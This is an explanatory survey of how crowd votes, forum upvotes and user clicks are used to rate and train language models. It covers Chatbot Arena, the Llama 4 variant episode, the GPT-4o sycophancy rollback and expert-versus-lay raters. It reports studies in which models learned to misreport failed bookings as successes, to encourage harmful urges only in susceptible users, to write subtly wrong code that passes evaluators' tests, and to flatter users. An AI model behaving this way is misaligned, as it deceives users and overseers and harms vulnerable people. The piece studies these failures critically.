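Harsher voters can also affect scores without changing anyone's preferences. In 2024 the share of decisive votes fell by about 14 percentage points. If a model wins two-thirds of the decisive votes against a rival, and every other vote counts as half a win for each, its lead is about 75 points when 64% of votes are decisive but about 58 when only 50% are. The order of the two models stays the same, but someone comparing leads from different years could conclude that the rival had partly caught up.

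The study gives some reason to treat training labels such as "good" and "bad" with more caution than choices between two answers. Voters in 2024 might have rejected answers that similar voters accepted in 2023, so a dataset that combines both years mixes two standards. Repeated votes on a fixed set of reference pairs could help correct for this.

### Would experts have voted the same way?

A more direct way to check for careless voting is to have specialists judge the same answers. In the original Chatbot Arena paper (2024), Chiang and colleagues found that the site's votes agreed with expert judgment, as Bakshi and colleagues note. Two of the site's offshoots have since run their own checks.

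Three experts judged a sample of 100 comparisons from Search Arena. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random votes. Because the sample is small, the margin of error is about nine points either way. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat disagreement as proof of a mistake, since only the person who wrote a prompt knows exactly what they wanted.

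The experts could also have been wrong. An expert who identifies the better answer 85% of the time and a voter who does so about 76% of the time would agree in 68% of cases if their errors were independent. If both are biased toward confident or well-formatted answers, they will agree more often without either being more accurate.

Agreement was higher in Zhuo, Jin and colleagues' *BigCodeArena* (2025), where people compare programs that two models wrote. The site runs both programs, so voters can click through a web page or play a game before choosing. Two programmers, each with more than five years' experience, rejudged 470 conversations without seeing the original votes. They ran all the code and had up to ten minutes for each conversation. One agreed with the original voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. The two programmers agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, about as often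 as they agreed with the voters.

The votes in this test differed from those of an ordinary open crowd. To speed up data collection, the organizers had recruited 15 volunteer experts, given them detailed guidelines, and pooled their votes with the public's. They had also discarded conversations in which nobody ran the code or the user wrote only one message, which probably removed many of the least careful votes.

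Still, being able to run the programs could explain some of the higher agreement. Zhuo and colleagues describe two programs for a photo gallery website that look equally plausible as code, but one is plainly better when both are run. Voters who see the running page can tell if it is broken, however well the answer is formatted. But the two offshoots had different voters and tasks, so comparing their results can't show how much running the programs helped. To measure that, an experiment would need to have the same people judge the same programs with and without running them.

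The harshest criticism comes from Surge AI, which examined 500 votes from Arena and disagreed with 52% of them. The company says voters skim for two seconds, then choose the answer that is longer or has more formatting or emojis. In one of its examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area.

Surge AI sells ratings by experts, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free public votes are unreliable. It doesn't say how it chose the 500 votes, who rechecked them, whether the checkers knew the original result, or how it counted ties. The treatment of ties matters because two careful people can easily disagree more often when there are four possible votes than when there are two. The examples show that voters sometimes reward false answers, which nobody disputes, but the 52% figure deserves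 much less weight than the checks with published procedures. The company also offers no measurements to support its claim about two seconds.

These checks make it unlikely that Arena's votes are mostly random or wrong, but voters could still share a bias. For example, voters who usually pick the better answer, but favor the longer one when the two are close in quality, could agree with experts most of the time. When many models are about equally good, those close cases can decide their ranking.

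### Choosing the variant that wins

A forum poster usually gets one attempt at a post, but AI companies can send several versions of a model to Arena and see which one voters like best. They have good reason to do this. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the site's scores. On an open site, some people also vote to promote a particular model rather than to judge the answers.

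Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from about 2 million comparisons and found that some companies were privately testing many versions at once. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, before Meta released Llama 4. A company could publish the score of its favorite version and withhold the rest. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of their own models seemed to appear in unusually few comparisons.

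Testing many versions can raise a score by luck alone. If ten versions are identical and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling the site. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

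Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is true, but the experiment was meant to show that a company can benefit from this error by publishing only the higher score. The remaining dispute is about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues' paper reports two simulated gains, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers chose to let the simulated versions vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

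Arena's figure is close to what chance should produce. A score based on 3,000 votes has a typical error of 5 or 6 points, and the highest of 50 such scores will be too high by a little more than two typical errors on average. This advantage disappears as new votes come in after the release. For companies that had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena promised to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

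Private testing also lets a company find the version that voters really do prefer, and new votes don't remove that advantage. Arena sees this as a benefit because it helps companies identify their best models. Whether it is a benefit depends on why voters prefer the winning version. It might reason better or use more headings, and more votes would confirm the preference in either case.

Access to the site's data may also help companies. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. They then trained a model on different mixtures of Arena data and other examples. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

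Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the experiment doesn't measure human votes. That is a fair objection to any claim about how much a model would gain on the site itself, but the result still shows that a model can get much better at Arena's kind of prompt without getting much better in general. Arena also denied favoring large companies, saying that any developer could test versions privately if the site had capacity and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

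### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model Meta released to the public was noticeably less expressive and used fewer emojis. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had openly labelled the Arena version "experimental", but many people assumed it was the public one.

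Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons involving the experimental version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that its answers in these were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When someone asked it for the time, according to Surge AI, it avoided the question and produced several bulleted options, bold text and emojis. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena added it, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

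Meta told reporters that the experimental version was optimized for chat and was one of several it was trying out. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid such versions. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

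The two versions came from the same model family, so the difference in rank makes it very plausible that changes in style can win many votes. However, Meta may have changed more than the style, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed. A fall of 30 places may also sound larger than it is, because models in the middle of the ranking can have very similar scores. Four other models ranked between Singh and colleagues' identical copies, whose scores differed by 17 points.

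Many of Arena's voters may have enjoyed a chattier assistant, which is a legitimate preference for casual conversation. If so, their votes measure popularity rather than ability, as with the French ranking. Termignon and colleagues write that the choice of prompts and the kind of people who decide to take part also influence such a ranking.

Arena changed its rules after the episode, and its policy is now to list only models that are generally available to the public. A company can still train its public model to please voters, and then everyone who uses the model also gets the longer answers and emojis.

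## What happened when upvotes and thumbs-up were used to train models?

In the early 2020s, researchers trained reward models on existing forum votes, which were free and available in the millions. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update within days because the model flattered people.

### Reddit comments as training pairs

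The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from baking to legal advice. Both comments in a pair respond to the same post, and a label records which one Reddit users preferred.

A higher score alone doesn't show that people preferred a comment, because older comments have had more time to collect votes. Kawin Ethayarajh and his colleagues therefore kept a pair in the dataset only if the later comment had the higher score. If a comment from noon has 40 points and one from 3 p.m. has 60, they include the pair and label the later comment as preferred. If the scores are reversed, they leave the pair out, since the noon comment may have scored higher only because it had more time to collect votes.

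This rule deals with the head start but not herding. Of two equally good comments, the later one might get a few lucky votes that attract more, and the dataset would record it as better. SHP's creators warn that people who voted without seeing the scores, as hired raters usually do, might have produced different labels, and that a model trained on SHP may not predict such votes well.

They also warn that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one. They make an exception for the history forum, whose moderators expect citations, but it supplies less than 1% of the pairs, while engineering, cooking and baking supply 42%. All 18 subreddits had at least 100,000 subscribers, and the creators expected their members to value helpful answers. SHP therefore can't show how a model trained on votes from a meme forum would behave.

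SteamSHP-XL, a reward model trained on SHP and on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, picked the preferred response in 72.8% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained on one forum did poorly when tested on an unrelated one, as with cooking and cars. On the cooking forum, training on fewer pairs improved accuracy on all but the most lopsided test pairs. The smaller training set included only pairs whose winner had at least twice the loser's score, and no more than five pairs per post. These tests measure how well a model predicts votes. They don't show whether an assistant trained with the model's scores would give better answers.

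A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange votes and has more than a million rows.

### Forum votes as a first lesson

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained reward models on millions of public judgments, including forum votes, and then on a much smaller set of labels for the task of interest. They hoped the first stage would reduce the number of expensive labels needed in the second.

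The public data included 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comment threads, and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism. The researchers gave each Stack Exchange answer with a non-negative vote count a score of

log₂(1 + votes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

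and paired only answers with different scores. Answers with 100 and 120 votes both score 7, so they can't form a pair. An accepted answer with 100 votes scores 8 and beats an unaccepted one with 170. The rounding removes many small differences that could easily be luck. For Reddit, the researchers simply labelled the comment with more upvotes as better, and they describe no correction for posting time.

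They then tested the models on seven tasks, including choosing the better of two summaries and judging whether an action is morally acceptable. With only 500 labelled pairs for a task, the earlier training on forum votes clearly improved accuracy in models with more than about a billion parameters, but not in smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the gain was smaller. Votes on physics questions and life advice could therefore partly replace labels for very different tasks.

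Classifying texts as good or bad seems to have been more useful for training than learning the detailed order of the votes. Models did better after learning to classify each text in a pair as good or bad than after learning to rank one above the other. The advantage averaged 5 percentage points with 500 task labels and 2 points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues think a model that has learned one community's ranking may have to unlearn it for a new task, and an experiment with artificial rankings supported this.

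Models first trained only to predict forum votes transferred badly, and usually ended up worse than models that skipped this stage. Training on votes helped consistently only when the model was also learning to write the upvoted text. The researchers guess that a model trained on votes alone picks up trivial features, such as text length or how often certain words occur.

They didn't test that guess, but it would explain how length bias gets into a reward model. The model can easily detect length in any pair, but it needs knowledge to detect a factual error. If longer answers win even slightly more often, the model can reduce its prediction errors by favoring them before it has learned anything about accuracy. This explanation also fits Wu's finding that a reward model's scores followed length more closely when half of its labels were swapped at random.

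### Volunteers with a leaderboard

OpenAssistant was a public project whose volunteers wrote and judged conversations for training a chatbot. Unlike Reddit voters, they knew what their judgments were for. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people contributed 461,292 quality ratings and 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's side of most conversations.

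Publicity largely determined who joined. The project grew out of the English-speaking open-source community, and many people joined when YouTube videos about it appeared. Spanish became its other main language because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning promoted the project. In a survey on the project's chat server, 89.1% of respondents identified as male and the median age was 26. About 2% of the volunteers (270 people) answered, and active members were probably the most likely to respond.

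A few power users supplied a significant proportion of the data, so their characteristics matter more than their numbers suggest. The count of 13,500 volunteers therefore overstates the variety of judgment in the dataset. The website encouraged heavy use with points, levels and leaderboards. Part of the reward for writing a reply depended on how other volunteers ranked it, so writers had a reason to write what the regulars liked.

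The project rated humor on its own five-point scale, separate from quality, to try to keep jokes from passing as good answers. A volunteer could mark a reply as very funny but very poor, whereas a Reddit upvote combines the two opinions. The instructions defined quality mainly as factual accuracy and helpfulness. Volunteers were supposed to read every reply before ranking, and to penalize padding but not length itself. However, the page where they wrote replies had a progress bar meant to encourage longer messages. Kilcher and colleagues don't test how well volunteers followed the instructions or kept the scales separate.

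Several people ranked each set of replies for OpenAssistant, which merged their rankings with Tideman's method. This method settles the most one-sided comparisons first. In the earlier example of raters split over answers A, B and C, it puts A first, while the Bradley-Terry model puts B first. OpenAssistant therefore used a different voting rule from the usual one before it trained any reward model.

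Training on the rankings gave mixed results. One version of Meta's LLaMA model was trained only to imitate the conversations, while another also went through reinforcement learning with a reward model. The second version had a higher rating in a test judged by language models (1,068 versus 979) but a lower score on a programming test (0.15 versus 0.20). Only two models were compared, so chance may explain some of the differences.

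Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the rankings helped less than expected because volunteers had ranked replies written by people, while the reward model had to score replies written by a model. Lambert also advises using preference data from a closely related model. The result is therefore only weak evidence against using volunteers as raters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see from usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

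OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on April 29, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. The company's longer post of May 2 said the update combined several changes, including changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the clicks probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

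An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. The main signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the main one, the candid answer wins by 1.10 to 1.05. At 0.6 of the weight, the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.12, so training favors flattery even though only the weight has changed.

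OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither post reports an experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that signal caused. According to the first post, OpenAI already used thumbs data in its normal training, so the update increased the role of user approval rather than introducing it.

OpenAI tested the update before release. The model did well on the company's standard test sets, and people in a small user trial seemed to like it. But OpenAI's user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and usage. A model trained partly on such clicks is likely to do well on these measures, so the trial wasn't an independent check. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process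 had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

It then promised to add sycophancy tests, to treat personality or honesty problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also planned to let users opt in to an early testing phase.

This case is good evidence that short-term approval can be a poor target for training. It provides almost no evidence about the effect of the rater pool's size, since the small group in the trial and the clicks from ordinary users agreed. OpenAI also didn't say who pressed the buttons, so we can't tell whether a different mix of users would have rewarded the same answers. Feedback that users gave in other ways after the release helped reveal the problem.

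### Experiments from before 2025

Three earlier studies had shown parts of the mechanism, on models that are now obsolete. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, had GPT-4 describe how the answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated how each feature affected the chance that raters preferred an answer. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

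The researchers next wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored an answer that agreed with the user's mistake above a truthful correction 95% of the time. The figure is this high partly because the corrections gave no further details, while the agreeing answers were persuasive texts that the researchers had selected from 4,096 attempts. When the truthful answer explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

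Crowdworkers who saw the explained corrections also tended to prefer them, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and couldn't look anything up, so they may have been persuaded by a good argument rather than pleased by agreement. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's judgments as one possible remedy. By Condorcet's reasoning, this would help on questions where most raters recognize the truth and make results worse where most don't.

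Reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more sycophantic in some ways, but the model was already sycophantic beforehand. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. Human approval was therefore one cause among several, and its effect depended on how the researchers used it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues checked human evaluators' verdicts against known correct answers, before and after RLHF. On programming tasks, the trained models wrote partly wrong code that still passed every test the evaluators had written. The code was also harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people look for. Removing visible faults while leaving hidden ones can raise approval without making the program correct. As with other shared mistakes, adding evaluators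 who check for the same errors wouldn't expose the faulty program.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Individual users can also have weaknesses that most others don't share. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, and some gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged those urges.

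When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged them, but gave everyone else appropriate advice.

That result shows that a careful majority may not outvote a few bad raters. For example, if 2% of users give encouragement +1 and good advice −1, and the other 98% do the reverse, a model that must treat everyone alike averages 0.96 for good advice and −0.96 for encouragement, so the majority wins. But a model that can tell the groups apart scores 1.0 by giving each group what it likes. The careful users never see the harmful answers, so they can't vote against them, and adding more careful users doesn't change this.

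Average scores also hide the problem. A random sample of 100 users would include nobody from the 2% about 13% of the time. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the model's test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations often helped, but in the booking task, the model trained on the filtered data stopped inventing bookings and instead talked users out of traveling.

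The main weakness is that Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and chose situations where they expected trouble. The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how common such users are. The danger is also smaller with hired raters, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer and so can learn to exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

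### Newer evidence on agreement

Agreeing with a user is often correct, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily a preference for flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied this method to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries chose among four answers. Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

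| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

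Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. This overall preference is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues also found only small differences, in four datasets. These findings count against the simple explanation that raters generally want flattery and models learn it from them.

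Training can amplify a weak preference. Suppose a reward model's scores follow a bell curve and favor the agreeable answer in 59% of pairs. If a developer generates 32 answers, half of them agreeable, and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will be agreeable about two-thirds of the time. With 4,096 answers, the figure rises to about three-quarters. A reward model trained mostly on valid claims might also learn to reward agreement in general, even with mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the human data to test it.

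Training can increase sycophancy even without human raters. One experiment used an AI judge to score a small Llama model's answers by written criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness, picked because they were likely to encourage agreement. It compared the result with training on criteria for the opposite values. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show the 20 values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the opposite criteria. The gap was 0.3 points after 10 steps. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. Replacing the rater pool with an AI judge therefore doesn't remove the problem if the judge's criteria reward the same behavior.

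The same study partly follows up the work on susceptible users. It tested 14 models and found that they wrongly agreed more often when a short profile of the user came before the question. The average increase was 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The models therefore adjusted their agreement to the person asking, even though nobody had trained them for this experiment. However, the users were again invented, and the test doesn't show whether training on approval caused the adjustment.

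The last row of the table is the most relevant to the make-up of a rater pool. On invalid moral claims, Arena voters clearly favored the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. Arena's voters had written the prompts themselves, so many were probably judging answers about their own conduct and may have wanted support they wouldn't want a stranger to get. The two groups also came from different places, saw different questions and answers, and followed different instructions, so the comparison can't show which differences mattered.

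## How much do labels depend on who the raters are?

Researchers can see how much labels depend on the raters by giving the same texts to different people, who may disagree because of skill, effort or values. A nurse may spot a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer that an accountant wouldn't recognize as wrong. A second nurse may miss it because she is skimming, and more time per answer might help her but not the accountant. Raters with different values can disagree without either making a mistake. For example, two mourners may understand a condolence message equally well, but one wants it to mention God and the other doesn't.

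### Poems and literary prose

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that people preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets. They chose five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, and used the first five imitations of each poet that ChatGPT-3.5 produced (Davis, 2024, *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*). In one experiment, 696 people rated ten of these poems on 14 qualities. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the ratings of the 230 participants who knew nothing about the poems' authorship. These participants rated the AI poems higher than the human ones on seven-point scales. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reports that Czech native speakers also preferred AI poems.

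Porter and Machery's experiment had no panel of experts, so it can't show that experts would have disagreed with its participants, 90.4% of whom said they read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery think the AI poems did well partly because they were easier to follow. When participants explained their guesses about authorship, they said that a poem didn't make sense more often for the human poems than for the AI ones. Davis finds the AI poems banal but accepts this explanation, and adds that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable. Davis also suspects that more popular poets, such as Kipling or Frost, would have done better.

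*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared experts with other readers. The researchers asked AI models and writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. Some of the AI passages came from models given only instructions and examples, and others came from a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had trained further on the imitated author's complete works.

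| How often readers chose the AI passage | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Instructions only: better writing | 27% | 57% |
| Trained on the author's books: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Trained on the author's books: better writing | 58% | 70% |

The percentages in the first two rows are converted from the published odds ratios. When the models had only instructions, the two groups disagreed about which passages were better written, with a gap of about 30 percentage points. After the further training, both groups preferred the AI passages and the gap shrank to 12 points. How much two rater pools disagree therefore depends on the texts as well as the raters.

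MFA-trained readers marked down passages that detection software flagged as AI writing, partly because of clichés, but general readers did not. The software flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions, compared with 3% of those from the model trained on the books. Most of the difference between the two groups disappeared when the passages no longer had this kind of writing.

The original gap may reflect taste as well as skill. Noticing a cliché takes skill, but how much it should count against a passage is partly a matter of taste, and the MFA-trained readers may have learned the same tastes from their shared education. They also wrote the human passages, although nobody judged their own.

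### Medical answers

Laypeople often fail to notice when a medical answer is wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated several chatbots' answers to patients' questions and gave all the models similarly good ratings. Five physicians rated the same answers. The laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more complete and accurate, but they put more trust in the Gemini answers that the physicians considered accurate. With only 15 raters, the study is weak evidence for either pattern.

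Larger studies also tend to find that laypeople like chatbot answers more than professionals do. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026) asked 123 Norwegians aged 16 to 20 and 31 health professionals to rate answers to young people's questions. Each question had one answer from GPT-4 and one from a professional at a government advice service, and participants did not know which was which. The young people rated GPT-4's answers higher for relevance and usefulness. The health professionals had no strong preference and often found GPT-4's answers too detailed or lacking in empathy.

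Expertise is only one possible reason for this difference. The professionals worked for the service that had supplied the human answers, and their average age was 49. Of the professionals, 60% had never used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, compared with 14% of the young people.

In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, 328 patients in three countries were more satisfied with ChatGPT's answers than with those of official institutions, by 0.70 points on a seven-point scale. Experts in earlier studies had judged the two sources comparable.

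But experts sometimes give higher ratings than other raters do. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in inflammatory bowel disease rated answers about that disease 4.32 out of 5 on average, while other clinicians rated them 3.95. Perhaps the specialists could confirm that an answer was right where the others were unsure.

Average ratings don't show what lay raters have overlooked. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for endorsement, which they define as a chatbot agreeing with a distressed person's view of why something happened or who was in the wrong. They collected nearly 9,000 GPT-5.6 answers to about 3,000 Reddit posts, having the model reply as a friend, as a therapist, or with no particular role. The model endorsed more as a friend than by default, and less as a therapist, yet lay raters found all the versions similarly helpful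 and desirable.

When two clinically trained raters both found endorsement in an answer, the majority of lay raters noticed it only 60% of the time. For answers without it, the lay majority was right 86% of the time. If 30 of 100 answers contained endorsement, the lay majority would find 18, miss 12 and wrongly flag about 10 others. Two AI judges that applied the same definitions agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters, so the definitions were probably clear enough to use. Chi and colleagues suspect that endorsement can make a conflict worse, but they did not study what happened to people who received such advice.

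Lay and expert verdicts were closer in BigCodeArena, where voters could run each program before choosing. People can't test medical advice as quickly, which may be one reason medical errors are easier to miss.

### Errors that nobody looked up

Raters may not look for errors they are able to find. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark errors in answers from several chatbots and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hidden instructions made some answers sound authoritative and others cautious. The researchers also checked a subset of the answers themselves, as stand-ins for experts.

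| Tone of the answer | Share that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Share that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unchanged | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers seem to have checked about 60 answers for each tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could probably recognize the tone. These weaknesses can't easily explain why the researchers found so many more errors than the crowdworkers in the unchanged and authoritative answers.

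Pay may be part of the explanation. Crowdworkers received 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes, which isn't long to read two answers and look up the facts in both. A worker who checked every claim would have earned less per hour than one who judged the answers by their tone. The study can't fully separate effort from skill, because some workers may not have known which claims to doubt.

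Combining the verdicts may also have hidden some errors that individual workers caught. The researchers usually collected four verdicts per answer and took the most common one, averaging ties. If each worker independently had a one-in-four chance of catching a given error, the error would show up in the combined verdict only about 16% of the time, counting a tie as half.

Standard attention checks wouldn't reveal this kind of inattention. In a first round, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt, and workers rated these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. Such a check catches people who click without reading, but someone can pass it by reading a few lines, so the high pass rate doesn't mean the workers checked facts.

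In the same check, workers also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They may have formed a bad impression of the whole answer and assumed its facts were wrong too.

The task also affected how much attention workers paid to errors. Errors influenced the overall score more when workers had to look for specific errors first than when they gave only a score. The researchers recruited both groups in the same way, so not every difference in apparent effort comes from who the raters are.

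### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some hired raters give their work to a chatbot. OpenAI has dismissed contractors for doing this, but the dismissals don't show how common it is. Reviewers may struggle to detect it from the quality of the work. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* reports that people did not consistently rate AI-written questionnaire texts as better or worse than human-written ones. A preference label is even harder to check, because it may be a single click that leaves no text to examine.

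When raters use a chatbot to choose between answers, the damage to the data depends partly on how many use the same one. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters judge a pair of answers themselves and prefer the short answer by 40 to 30. The other 30 paste the pair into the same chatbot, which picks the long answer. The long answer then wins 60 to 40, and 30 of the labels look like separate opinions but came from one model.

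### Careless, or looking for something else?

A company that checks only how often raters disagree with the others may be unable to tell careless raters from careful ones with a strong preference. Suppose that in 20 comparisons, the panel's majority prefers the short answer 10 times and the long one 10 times. One rater clicks at random and matches the majority about 10 times. Another reads everything and always chooses the short answer, because she uses chatbots on her phone and dislikes scrolling. She also matches the majority 10 times.

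If both raters repeated the 20 comparisons, the first would make the same choice about 10 times and the second all 20 times. But consistency doesn't prove that a rater is careful, since someone who always picked the short answer to finish sooner would be just as consistent. The company could check for this by asking raters for their reasons or including pairs in which the short answer is clearly wrong.

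The same difficulty arises with readers of literary prose. Kappa measures their agreement, with 0 meaning they agree no more often than chance and 1 meaning they always agree. For the writing quality of AI passages from models given only instructions, kappa was 0.41 among MFA-trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. If chance alone produces 50% agreement, these values mean that two MFA-trained readers agreed about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%.

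Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected the general readers to agree less because their tastes vary more. These readers leaned clearly towards the AI passages, so their choices were not pure noise, but many could still have been careless. When judging quality, they chose the book-trained model's passages 70% of the time. That would happen if 40% of them chose at random and the rest chose the AI passage 83% of the time, but also if every reader were careful and 70% of them preferred that kind of writing.

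### Values across and within countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries, to study differences in values for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They included groups of 300 in the UK and the US that roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. In late 2023, participants described their background and values, then talked to a selection of 21 chatbots on topics they chose, some deliberately controversial. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". *PRISM-X* (2026) reuses the data for experiments on personalised chatbots, because few other datasets link people's preferences to such detailed profiles.

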